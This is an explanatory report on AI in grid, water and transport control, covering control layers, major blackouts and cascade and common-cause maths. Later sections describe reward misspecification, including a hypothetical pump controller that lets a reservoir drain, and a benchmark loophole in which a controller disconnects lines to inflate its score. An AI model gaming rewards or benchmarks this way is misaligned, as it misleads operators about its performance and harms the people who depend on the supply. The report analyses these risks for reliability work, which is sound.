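# AI in Control of Power, Water and Transport: Erratic Behaviour, Unpredicted Failure, and Accidental versus Intended Harm

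## How power, water and transport are controlled, and where AI enters

Electricity, water and transport are essential utilities, services whose loss quickly endangers health, safety or the economy. Computers have operated much of their equipment for decades. They open valves, start pumps, change signals and hold power stations close to a target output, mostly by following fixed rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. Utilities are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. In most documented cases the AI produces forecasts, and in a few its role is closer to that of a controller. The harm an AI system can do depends on which equipment it can operate and how much time people have to reverse its actions.

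Operational technology (OT) is the engineers' term for computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. An error in OT can overheat a transformer or send untreated water into a main, not just corrupt a record as an error in an office system might.

### The control loop, and a grid that lost two power stations

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target and computes a correction, and an actuator carries the correction out. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats. The best-known loop in a power station is the governor. Its sensor reads the speed of the turbine shaft, which turns in step with the frequency of the whole grid, 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Britain. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the turbines slow slightly, and the governor opens the valve to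 admit more steam, gas or water. A water tower can use the same kind of loop, with a level gauge as the sensor, a small computer as the controller and a pump as the actuator.

A disturbance on the British grid on 9 August 2019 shows ordinary automation at work, without AI. At 4.52 in the afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection relays, devices that monitor a line and trip its circuit breakers when they measure a fault, cleared the disturbance in under 0.1 seconds, and the line was back in service after about 20 seconds, according to the interim report of National Grid ESO (2020), the company that then balanced the grid. This was routine, but about a quarter of a second after the strike, by the timeline in Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout*, the Hornsea offshore wind farm began to lose output, and almost at once a steam turbine at the Little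 Barford gas station tripped as well. National Grid ESO's final technical report gives losses of 737 and 244 megawatts (MW) for the two sites. Including some small generators on local networks, the initial loss was 1,131 MW.

What happens next on any grid follows a sequence of layers, each with its own time to act. The first is not a control action at all. Spinning generators and motors hold kinetic energy, and this inertia determines how fast the frequency falls in the first moments, as the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016) explains in a report on frequency response. The initial rate follows from a short formula:

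df/dt = −(f₀ × P) / (2 × E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, P the power lost and E the energy stored in the rotating machines. For example, if a 50 Hz grid that stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds loses 1,000 MW, its frequency starts to fall at 0.125 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast, and every later layer of control would have half the time to act.

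Primary control comes next. The *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, defines it as the immediate response of governors, motors and other devices acting on local measurements. These devices act without instructions from the control room. Together with batteries and other fast sources, they have to stop the frequency falling in the first few seconds and steady it within tens of seconds. Britain was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve that afternoon, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source, and 475 MW of batteries responded.

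It was not enough, partly because of the protection equipment itself. Many small generators have a relay that disconnects them when frequency changes too quickly, since a rapid change can mean that their part of the network has separated from the rest. The fall in frequency tripped these relays and removed another 350 MW. The last automatic layer then cut off about 5 per cent of demand to protect the other 95 per cent, The Independent reported. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, an analysis from the UK Energy Research Centre, treats this disconnection as a success despite the loss of supply, because it arguably saved the system from complete collapse.

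The control room's main role begins only after this. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) uses NERC's definition, in which secondary control works in minutes, through a central computer that sends new targets to power stations and through the dispatcher's manual adjustments. The frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes. A slower, tertiary layer then rearranges generation so that reserves are ready for the next loss.

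No grid dispatcher could approve the actions of the first seconds one by one, so an AI system in the primary layer would have to act by itself, as governors and relays already do. In the secondary layer, a person has time to read a suggestion and refuse it, but not always to check it thoroughly.

### Controllers, supervisory systems and independent protection

Most control loops in a plant run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors and sets its actuators many times a second. A remote terminal unit (RTU) does similar work at an outlying site, such as a pumping station, and sends data to a control centre. At the level above, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from many sites and let operators send commands back. A distributed control system does the same job within one plant.

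Protection relays and safety instrumented systems operate separately from this chain of command. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it does no harm. At a waterworks, such a system might shut off a chlorine line when a detector measures a leak, whatever the main controller is doing. Railways have long had something comparable in interlocking, which prevents a signaller from clearing two trains onto conflicting routes. This protection is most valuable when it shares nothing with the controller it guards against. Even independent devices can make a failure worse, however. In August 2019, the relays on small generators each acted on their own measurements and settings, and together they deepened the shortage.

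People often confuse the terms used for the safety and security of this equipment. Safety means freedom from physical harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Security means protecting systems and information against people who intend to misuse them. Specialists divide it into confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the data or the program without authority) and availability. A threat is a person or group with the will and means to cause harm.

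On 9 August 2019 the hazard was a loss of generation larger than the reserve. There was no threat, because the trigger was lightning and nobody intended harm. If an intruder had switched off the same wind farm and turbine, the hazard would have been identical. Inertia, batteries and the disconnection of customers would have worked in the same way, because none of them depends on the reason for the loss. The reason matters to the people who investigate the event, pay for it and try to prevent the next one.

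### AI on the levels of the Purdue model

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe an industrial network. It arranges equipment in levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the company's business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the fullest official account of where AI fits in these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

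| Level | Equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for finding deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers: PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
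| 3 | Site-wide supervision, archives of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and office data to find faults and intruders |

The table lists what the agencies call "established and potential" uses, so it shows where AI can be used, but not how widely it is used. Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, near the equipment, while language models typically stay in the business levels and work, if at all, on data that the operator has exported from the plant.

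Predictive machine learning turns data into a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or the likelihood that a pump bearing will fail. Reinforcement learning produces actions. A program tries many actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward or penalty after each. It gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action in any state. On a grid, the actions might be how much to discharge a battery or which line to switch, and the reward might fall whenever a line overloads. A policy learned from a poorly chosen reward or an inaccurate simulator can choose bad actions on the real grid.

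A large language model generates text in response to text. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An AI agent based on a language model uses it to plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. After a generator trips, the agent could read the alarms, look up the operating procedure, run a power-flow calculation and draft an instruction, or send the instruction if it is connected to the control system. Speed is one of several obstacles, and CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), a problem that grows when the AI takes an active part in control.

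### Forecast, advice and closed-loop control

How much a fault in any of these systems matters depends on which of three levels of authority the system has over equipment. A forecasting system predicts what is likely to happen and passes the prediction to people or other software. An advisory system proposes an action, and a person decides whether to take it. A closed-loop control system reads sensors and acts on equipment without a person approving each action.

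The boundaries between forecasting, advice and control are not firm. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90 per cent of the state's electrical load, uses a program called security-constrained economic dispatch to set output targets for generators and prices in real time. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most pricing anomalies in the real-time market came from erroneous input data to this program, and that some could go undetected for more than six months. A forecast fed into such a program helps to set the output of power stations, even if its makers call it only a forecast. Advice also comes close to control when a tired dispatcher always accepts it.

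The named, working AI systems are in forecasting. ERCOT has built two machine-learning tools, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption at short notice. Both tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps, and they update every hour. Each averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather conditions. Staff view the results in an internal web tool for analysing trends, so in the use ERCOT describes, a person would review a bad forecast before it affected a power station.

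The record of AI giving advice consists more of plans than of systems in use. In August 2025 ERCOT was still developing its machine-learning detector for price anomalies and using rule-based checks in the meantime. It lists only as a potential use language models that would interpret the state of the grid and recommend emergency measures, including cutting off customers. ERCOT says adoption "has been slow", partly because engineers hesitate to rely on a model whose workings they cannot follow. In addition, much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered over separate systems, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, similarly concluded from its own experiments that AI had enormous potential but would take time to deliver it.

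There is little documentation of learning systems in closed-loop control of large grids, although researchers have worked on the idea for years and have good results in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that agents have performed strongly under normal conditions in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of simulated-grid competitions, but that deployment on real grids "remains limited". It attributes the core difficulty to the system architecture around the learning program, not to the choice of algorithm alone. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and does not guarantee that the program will avoid a catastrophic action in a rare disturbance. On a real grid, protection systems and feasibility checks enforce physical limits in real time while operators decide on strategy. Training on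 a large, realistic grid also often takes too much computation. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) likewise cites safety constraints and rare but critical events as difficulties. The grid's own operator called the double loss of August 2019 extremely rare and unexpected, and a policy learns little about events that hardly ever appear in its training.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, also describe real-world use as underexplored. Several of them work for ISO New England, a grid operator, which gives their judgement some weight. But such remarks also serve to introduce a paper's own contribution, so they are weaker evidence than a count of operators using the technology would be.

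*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, a 2020 paper, describes prototype software in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, in eastern China. The software exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes, and took under 20 milliseconds to compute actions for regulating voltage and reducing transmission losses. The reported evidence comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. The five-minute cycle also leaves a dispatcher time to approve each action, so the prototype does not by itself show that the software controlled the grid in a closed loop, without human approval.

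More recent statements sound bolder. Robert Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that grids, factories and data centres are moving AI "into the control loop" and that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He names no operator, and he heads Dragos, a company that sells the kind of industrial security monitoring he recommends. The preface to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, states as a premise that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe, but it names no system.

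Such claims may differ from ERCOT's caution partly because more than a year separates them, and partly because of scale. An AI controller for one battery farm is far easier to introduce than one for the Texas grid, and may attract no public report. CISA and its partners note that some modern PLCs already run small predictive models, and that manufacturers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, including models that predict grid frequency. An operator can therefore acquire AI along with a replacement controller, without it appearing on a list of the operator's AI projects.

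Road transport is the clearest working case of closed-loop control. Waymo's taxis in American cities steer and brake with the help of learned models and without a driver aboard. Groups of them have at times come to a standstill in traffic. However, each car's system controls only one vehicle, which is a different kind of authority from dispatching a railway's trains or setting a whole city's traffic signals.

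The evidence is weaker for waterworks than for grids. The joint guidance lists dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control among the systems that can physically harm people, but it names no operator that has given AI control of one. Pendleton and colleagues describe a possible failure of an AI-enabled control system at a water utility that leaves the pipes dry.

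## What turns a local fault into harm to a whole society

A failure harms a whole society when it affects a large part of the population, outlasts people's reserves and stops other services that depend on the failed one. Most faults in power, water and transport meet none of these conditions, because protection equipment isolates the broken part and the rest of the network keeps working. The exceptions become widespread through either a cascade or a common-cause failure. In a cascade, one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail too. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a dependency.

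### People, duration and dependent services

The harm from a power cut depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people it affects, and it grows in steps as reserves run out. A tower block may have some hours of water in a roof tank after its pumps stop. A hospital may have generator fuel for a day or two, and a mobile-phone mast may have batteries for only a few hours. As each reserve runs out, people lose water, medical care or communication as well as electricity. A million people without power for one hour lose as many person-hours of supply as 10,000 people without it for 100 hours, but most of the million only have to wait, while the 10,000 run short of water, medicine and heat.

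Official definitions can leave open how many people a failure must affect, and for how long, before it counts as harm to a whole society. For example, US policy, as summarised by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, treats a system as critical infrastructure if its loss would have a significant impact on national security, economic stability, public health or safety.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, uses the term more broadly, to cover both harm to a society as a whole and sufficiently widespread harm to individuals and groups. One of its fictional examples is an email assistant that gradually makes much of the population distrustful. The taxonomy sorts risks by accountability instead of size, based on whether one group is answerable for the technology, what effects that group expected and whether it intended harm. The six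 types are diffuse responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

Their example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Judged by how many people are affected, for how long, and which services are disrupted, a huge but brief financial loss may therefore matter less than a less costly blackout, because harm to patients whose ventilators lose power cannot be undone. Like the trading programs, controllers with different owners could together destabilise a power grid even if each worked as its owner intended.

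### How one failure causes the next

A simple branching model shows why some cascades stop after a step or two while others cross half a continent. Suppose that each failure causes, on average, r further failures. The first failure causes r others, these cause r² more, and so on. With r below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each failure causes r further failures on average, the average cascade contains 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Even at 0.99, many faults cause no further failure, so a grid can look healthy when a small loss of margin would make the average cascade much larger. AI software that saved money by running lines closer to their limits might raise r from 0.9 to 0.95, which would double the average cascade even if the number of initial faults stayed the same. Software that detected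 an overload early and moved power elsewhere would lower r.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes how their distribution changes around r = 1. Below 1, cascades beyond a certain size become exponentially rare, and that size grows as r approaches 1. At exactly 1, this cutoff disappears and the sizes follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, meaning that very large cascades are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) gives an exponent of one half for this critical case, so a cascade 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer. Above 1, a cascade either dies out early or spreads through much of the network.

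The distribution of real blackout sizes also has a heavy tail. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites analyses of large North American blackouts whose sizes followed a power law. A planner who used a bell curve to extrapolate from ordinary outages would wrongly dismiss a blackout affecting tens of millions of people as practically impossible.

The heavy tail may have a cause other than grids operating near r = 1. Some researchers conjecture that a grid drives itself to this critical point, but *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* calls the process unclear. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces the tail to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a failure that cuts one off causes a large blackout even if few lines have tripped. In the paper's simulations, city sizes with an exponent of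 1.37 produced blackouts with the same tail, while evenly distributed city sizes did not. With that exponent, a blackout ten times larger is about 23 times rarer, compared with about three times in the critical branching model. If this explanation is right, better control could make large blackouts less frequent without removing the heavy tail. *Scale-free cascading failures* still describes the pattern's origin as not well understood.

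The branching model also simplifies by keeping r constant and treating all failures alike, wherever they happen. On a real grid, the power from a tripped line shifts at once to other lines, so the next overload can be far away, and r can rise as the cascade uses up the remaining margin. The model leaves out operators' interventions, and its simplest form has no limit on the size of the network. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) relaxes the assumption that all failures are alike by modelling several kinds of outage together, such as tripped lines and disconnected customers.

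### When several parts share a flaw

Engineers often install a second unit to take over if the first fails. Suppose each unit fails with a probability of 0.001 when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both, the probability is approximately:

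P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the probability that one unit fails. With β at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that, so the tenth of failures that share a cause accounts for almost all the risk. Adding a third unit therefore gives almost no extra protection.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two units fail together | Three units fail together |
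|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Two units that run the same flawed model and receive the same data tend to fail together. This is why robotaxis with the same software can stop at the same time. An attacker who finds a flaw in one unit can also exploit it in others that run the same model.

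Buying the second model from a different company may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback. Answers to some questions may also have leaked into the training data. The result concerns forecasts of events, not the control of equipment, and such a correlation cannot be used as a value of β in the formula.

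*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a statistical objection: two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance, even if neither depends on the other. How much of their agreement is excessive depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. That choice matters for explaining the errors, but less for a utility that wants a backup. If both models fail in a rare storm, the backup is useless, whether they fail because they share training data or because the case is hard.

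*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. An operator might therefore find an equally accurate backup that makes different mistakes. The paper also describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but reduces overall welfare because they all make the same errors. Similarly, if a region's utilities all chose the same forecasting model because it was the best on the market, one flaw could affect the whole region.

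### The North American blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy failed. bad.technology's *Northeast Blackout 2003* attributes this to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program access the same data. The alarm process entered an endless loop, stopped processing new events and displayed no error message. The task force dates the utility's computer failures to between 14:14 and 15:59. Three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines failed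 between 15:05 and 15:57. The last stage was much faster. Another major line tripped just before 16:06, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands.

The software was only one cause of the blackout. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees near its lines. BTW Media likewise argues that the popular story of a single defective program leaves out a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance and coordination.

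The loss of electricity quickly cut off other services. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the blackout stopped lifts, refrigeration and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings of more than six floors. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths in the city than expected, an increase of 28 per cent. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. The researchers suggested physical strain without lifts or subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies as possible reasons. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that accidental deaths rose by about 122 per cent in the 2003 blackout, and that deaths from other causes also rose, by about 25 per cent.

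Although software could not have trimmed the trees, an AI system could have helped most in the hour between the first major line failure and the final cascade. If it had read the line measurements directly, it could have detected that lines were tripping without alarms, and recommended moving power elsewhere or disconnecting some customers. A simple program that checked whether the alarm process was still running could have warned operators of the alarm failure without AI. An AI assistant that only summarised the alarms would have made matters worse, because it would have reported that nothing was wrong.

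### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of the official investigation, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage, with several interacting factors and no single root cause.

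Some of the current on an alternating-current grid does no lasting work and only builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields. The power associated with this current is called reactive power, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than they should have, and faced no financial penalty for it.

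Earlier that day, operators had damped two oscillations on the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low. By 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and staff had to switch the rest by hand. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. About 20 seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed across several regions within two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Some tripped too early because their protection settings were below the required limits.

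Automatic disconnection of customers stopped the fall in frequency in Britain in 2019. It worked as designed in this cascade but could not stop it, because it responds to a shortage of generation, and taking load off the lines tends to raise the voltage further. According to the panel's simulations, greater inertia would not have saved the system either, but larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have.

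An automatic controller could most clearly have improved the switching of the reactors. The voltage began its final rise at about 12:32:00, almost a minute before the first large trip. That left too little time for the manual procedure but plenty for a computer. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which need not involve AI. EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, notes that the rise in voltage was not unexpected, so a fixed rule might have been enough.

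AI could have worsened an earlier step if many solar farms had used similar software to follow the same price signal. They could have cut their output together and made the voltage rise faster. AI would also have had no earlier European blackout of this kind to learn from. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures outside its training assumptions, and recommends limiting its autonomy.

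The evidence on deaths is less certain for the 2025 Iberian blackout than for New York. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but their interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Their estimate of 94 excess deaths among people aged 65 to 84 was more certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* later estimated about 160 deaths beyond the seven that Spain had officially confirmed. By contrast, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area.

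### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which runs with deep access to Windows computers to detect intruders. The computers crashed, and many could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took days in some organisations because staff had to repair many machines by hand.

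This was a common-cause failure with hardly any cascade among the computers, so reducing r would not have helped. An organisation with two servers running the same Falcon software could have lost both at once. The wider harm came from disruption to services that depended on the computers.

The critical step was releasing the file to so many customers at once. CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its validation software had let the file through. An AI system monitoring the first few thousand computers could have stopped the release when they began to crash, but only if CrowdStrike had sent the file out in stages. In a staged release, a rule that stopped it after a fixed number of crashes would have worked just as well. An AI agent with authority to approve and install updates across a utility's control centres could repeat the error on equipment that operates pumps or switches. If the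 agent ran on the affected computers, it would also be unable to help repair them.

### AI's own need for power and water

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, while the operators of those services increasingly rely on AI. Electricity is already a bottleneck for US data centres, according to *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene.

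Two-way dependence between the grid and AI systems can enlarge a cascade even when each link is weak. Suppose each grid failure causes 0.8 further grid failures on average, which gives an expected total of 5, counting the first. Now suppose each grid failure also disables 0.2 AI systems on average, and each disabled system causes 0.5 more grid failures. This adds only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the average, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected total to 10. These figures are invented. Backup power for the AI systems would reduce the 0.2, and controllers that can work without their AI would reduce the 0.5.

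Recovery could suffer most. After the Iberian collapse, voice communication failed at local network companies and power stations, which slowed the restoration, although the main grid operators' systems kept working. A utility that reached its AI through a public network and a distant data centre could lose access in the same way, just when it had to restart the grid. The Iberian panel recommends at least 24 hours of communication that does not depend on public networks, and realistic restart tests every three years. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky also calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI. Utilities could combine the two kinds of test by practising a restart with the AI switched off.

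## Erratic behaviour: when a working AI controller does not do what operators expect

An AI controller can interrupt a supply while every sensor, pump and line of code works as its makers intended. Erratic behaviour means actions that vary or depart from what operators expect, even though conditions are ordinary and no part is broken. "Erratic" describes how the actions look to operators, but they may follow regularly from how engineers trained the controller.

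Suppose a town's pumps stay off while its reservoir empties. The cause could be a broken part, such as a level gauge stuck at "full"; a bug, such as code that reads feet as metres, contrary to its specification; or an attack, in which an intruder alters the readings. The behaviour is erratic if the gauge is accurate, the code matches its specification and nobody has interfered, yet the learned policy keeps the pumps off. An engineer who checked only for broken parts, bugs and intruders would find nothing, and the reservoir would empty again. Fixing the problem requires changing the reward, the training data or the limits on what the controller may do.

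HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column by Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, argues that unpredictability is inherent in machine learning. Bailey imagines a grid controller that cuts off a region because its calculations favour doing so, but cites no real case. The claim about machine learning is also too general, because a trained policy with fixed parameters and no built-in randomness returns the same action every time it receives the same input. However, people have no practical way to work out beforehand what it will return for every possible input.

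### A pump controller that drains its reservoir

The simplest source of erratic behaviour is an objective that omits something operators care about, or gives it too little weight. For example, a controller might learn to run the pumps that fill a reservoir, with a reward equal to the money it saves on electricity minus 300 for each hour the reservoir is below its minimum level. If leaving the pumps off saves 400 an hour, the controller still gains 100 for each hour below the minimum. It will therefore let the reservoir drain, and better training will only make it do so more reliably.

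Raising the penalty to 500 fixes this case, because the penalty for an hour below the minimum now exceeds the saving by 100. But the saving depends on the price of electricity. On a winter evening when an hour without pumping saves 700, the controller will drain the reservoir again.

Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. Suppose that leaving the pumps off saves an amount s for certain, and carries a probability q that demand then pushes the level below the minimum for an hour. With a penalty p, the expected reward is s − qp, so the controller takes the risk whenever

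q < s / p

With s at 400 and p at 500, the controller accepts any risk below 80 per cent. To limit the risk to 1 per cent, the utility would have to raise the penalty, p, to 40,000.

A penalty of that size creates other problems. The controller would keep the reservoir almost full all the time, and water that stands for days loses its chlorine. The reward does not include water quality, so the controller would not take this loss into account. The penalty also depends only on the number of hours the level is below the minimum, so a further drop of two metres within the same hour does not increase it. The utility can add a term for each of these problems, but only if it thinks of them beforehand. Every weight it chooses also determines how much of one thing the controller will give up for another, including things the utility would never willingly trade.

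### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Much of the experimental work on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, the operator of France's transmission grid. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2023, also used it. Every five minutes of simulated time, a controller can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change generator output. The run ends early if the grid collapses. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes test grids of 5 to 118 substations.

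*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces the leading methods from 2019 programs that learned partly by imitation to a 2022 program modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. The 2022 program simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. A 2019 entry introduced a rule that the controller does nothing until a line approaches its limit, and all later entries kept that rule.

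Zetto and colleagues then compared controllers on a 14-substation grid, in runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. With no action, the grid lasted 847 steps on average, about three days. With a controller trained by a standard method, the deep Q-network, it lasted only 89 steps, or about seven and a half hours, which was worse than having no controller. With the best controller, an AlphaZero-style program, it lasted 7,937 steps, or 98.43 per cent of the period.

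The choice of reward alone accounted for much of the difference. The same AlphaZero-style program lasted only 4,484 steps when its reward combined several objectives, while the most successful reward depended only on whether the grid survived. A utility that adds a term for everything it cares about may therefore get a controller that learns badly, but a reward based on survival alone ignores the drawbacks of the actions that keep the grid running.

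In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) also tested standard learning methods on larger grids, using a benchmark they designed with grid operators. The table shows the share of a simulated month for which the grid stayed in operation in their tests of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method.

| Simulated grid | Learned policy alone | With a rule to do nothing while lines are below 95% of capacity | With a rule to restore the normal layout when lines are below 95% |
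|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance only | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with surprise outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with surprise outages and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, the rule to do nothing raised survival from 74 to 99 per cent. This suggests that much of the trouble came from actions the policy took when the grid needed none. On the larger grids, no method exceeded 29 per cent. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and used off-the-shelf methods, so the figures do not show the best the technology can do. But real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes.

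Marchesini and colleagues also tried a more refined version of the reservoir's penalty, using a training method that penalises broken limits and adjusts the penalties during training. On the 14-substation grid, controllers trained this way overloaded lines more severely than those trained without such penalties. The researchers suspect that the penalties made the task too difficult to learn.

A controller can also score well for a reason that has little to do with running a grid well. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a 2026 successor of the competitions, on a 118-node network. The controller uses optimisation and short simulations instead of a learned policy, and it completed 189 of 208 week-long tests. The benchmark simulates attacks that disconnect lines, but it cancels an attack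 in any region where an attackable line is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one line disconnected in each of the three regions. In 764 local runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706.

A real grid without those lines would have less in reserve, and an attacker could choose another target, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge. Here, people found the loophole and disclosed it. A learning program rewarded by the same score could find it too, and its owners might mistake its high scores for good operation.

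### Small changes in input and gradual changes in the plant

A controller that chooses among separate actions can switch abruptly from one to another. Suppose a policy scores each switching action and carries out the one with the highest score. If opening line A scores 5.01 and opening line B scores 5.00, a slight change in one meter reading can put B ahead and send the power along a different route. Fixed rules have thresholds too, but engineers chose them and operators know where they are. In a learned policy, the thresholds can lie anywhere, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it.

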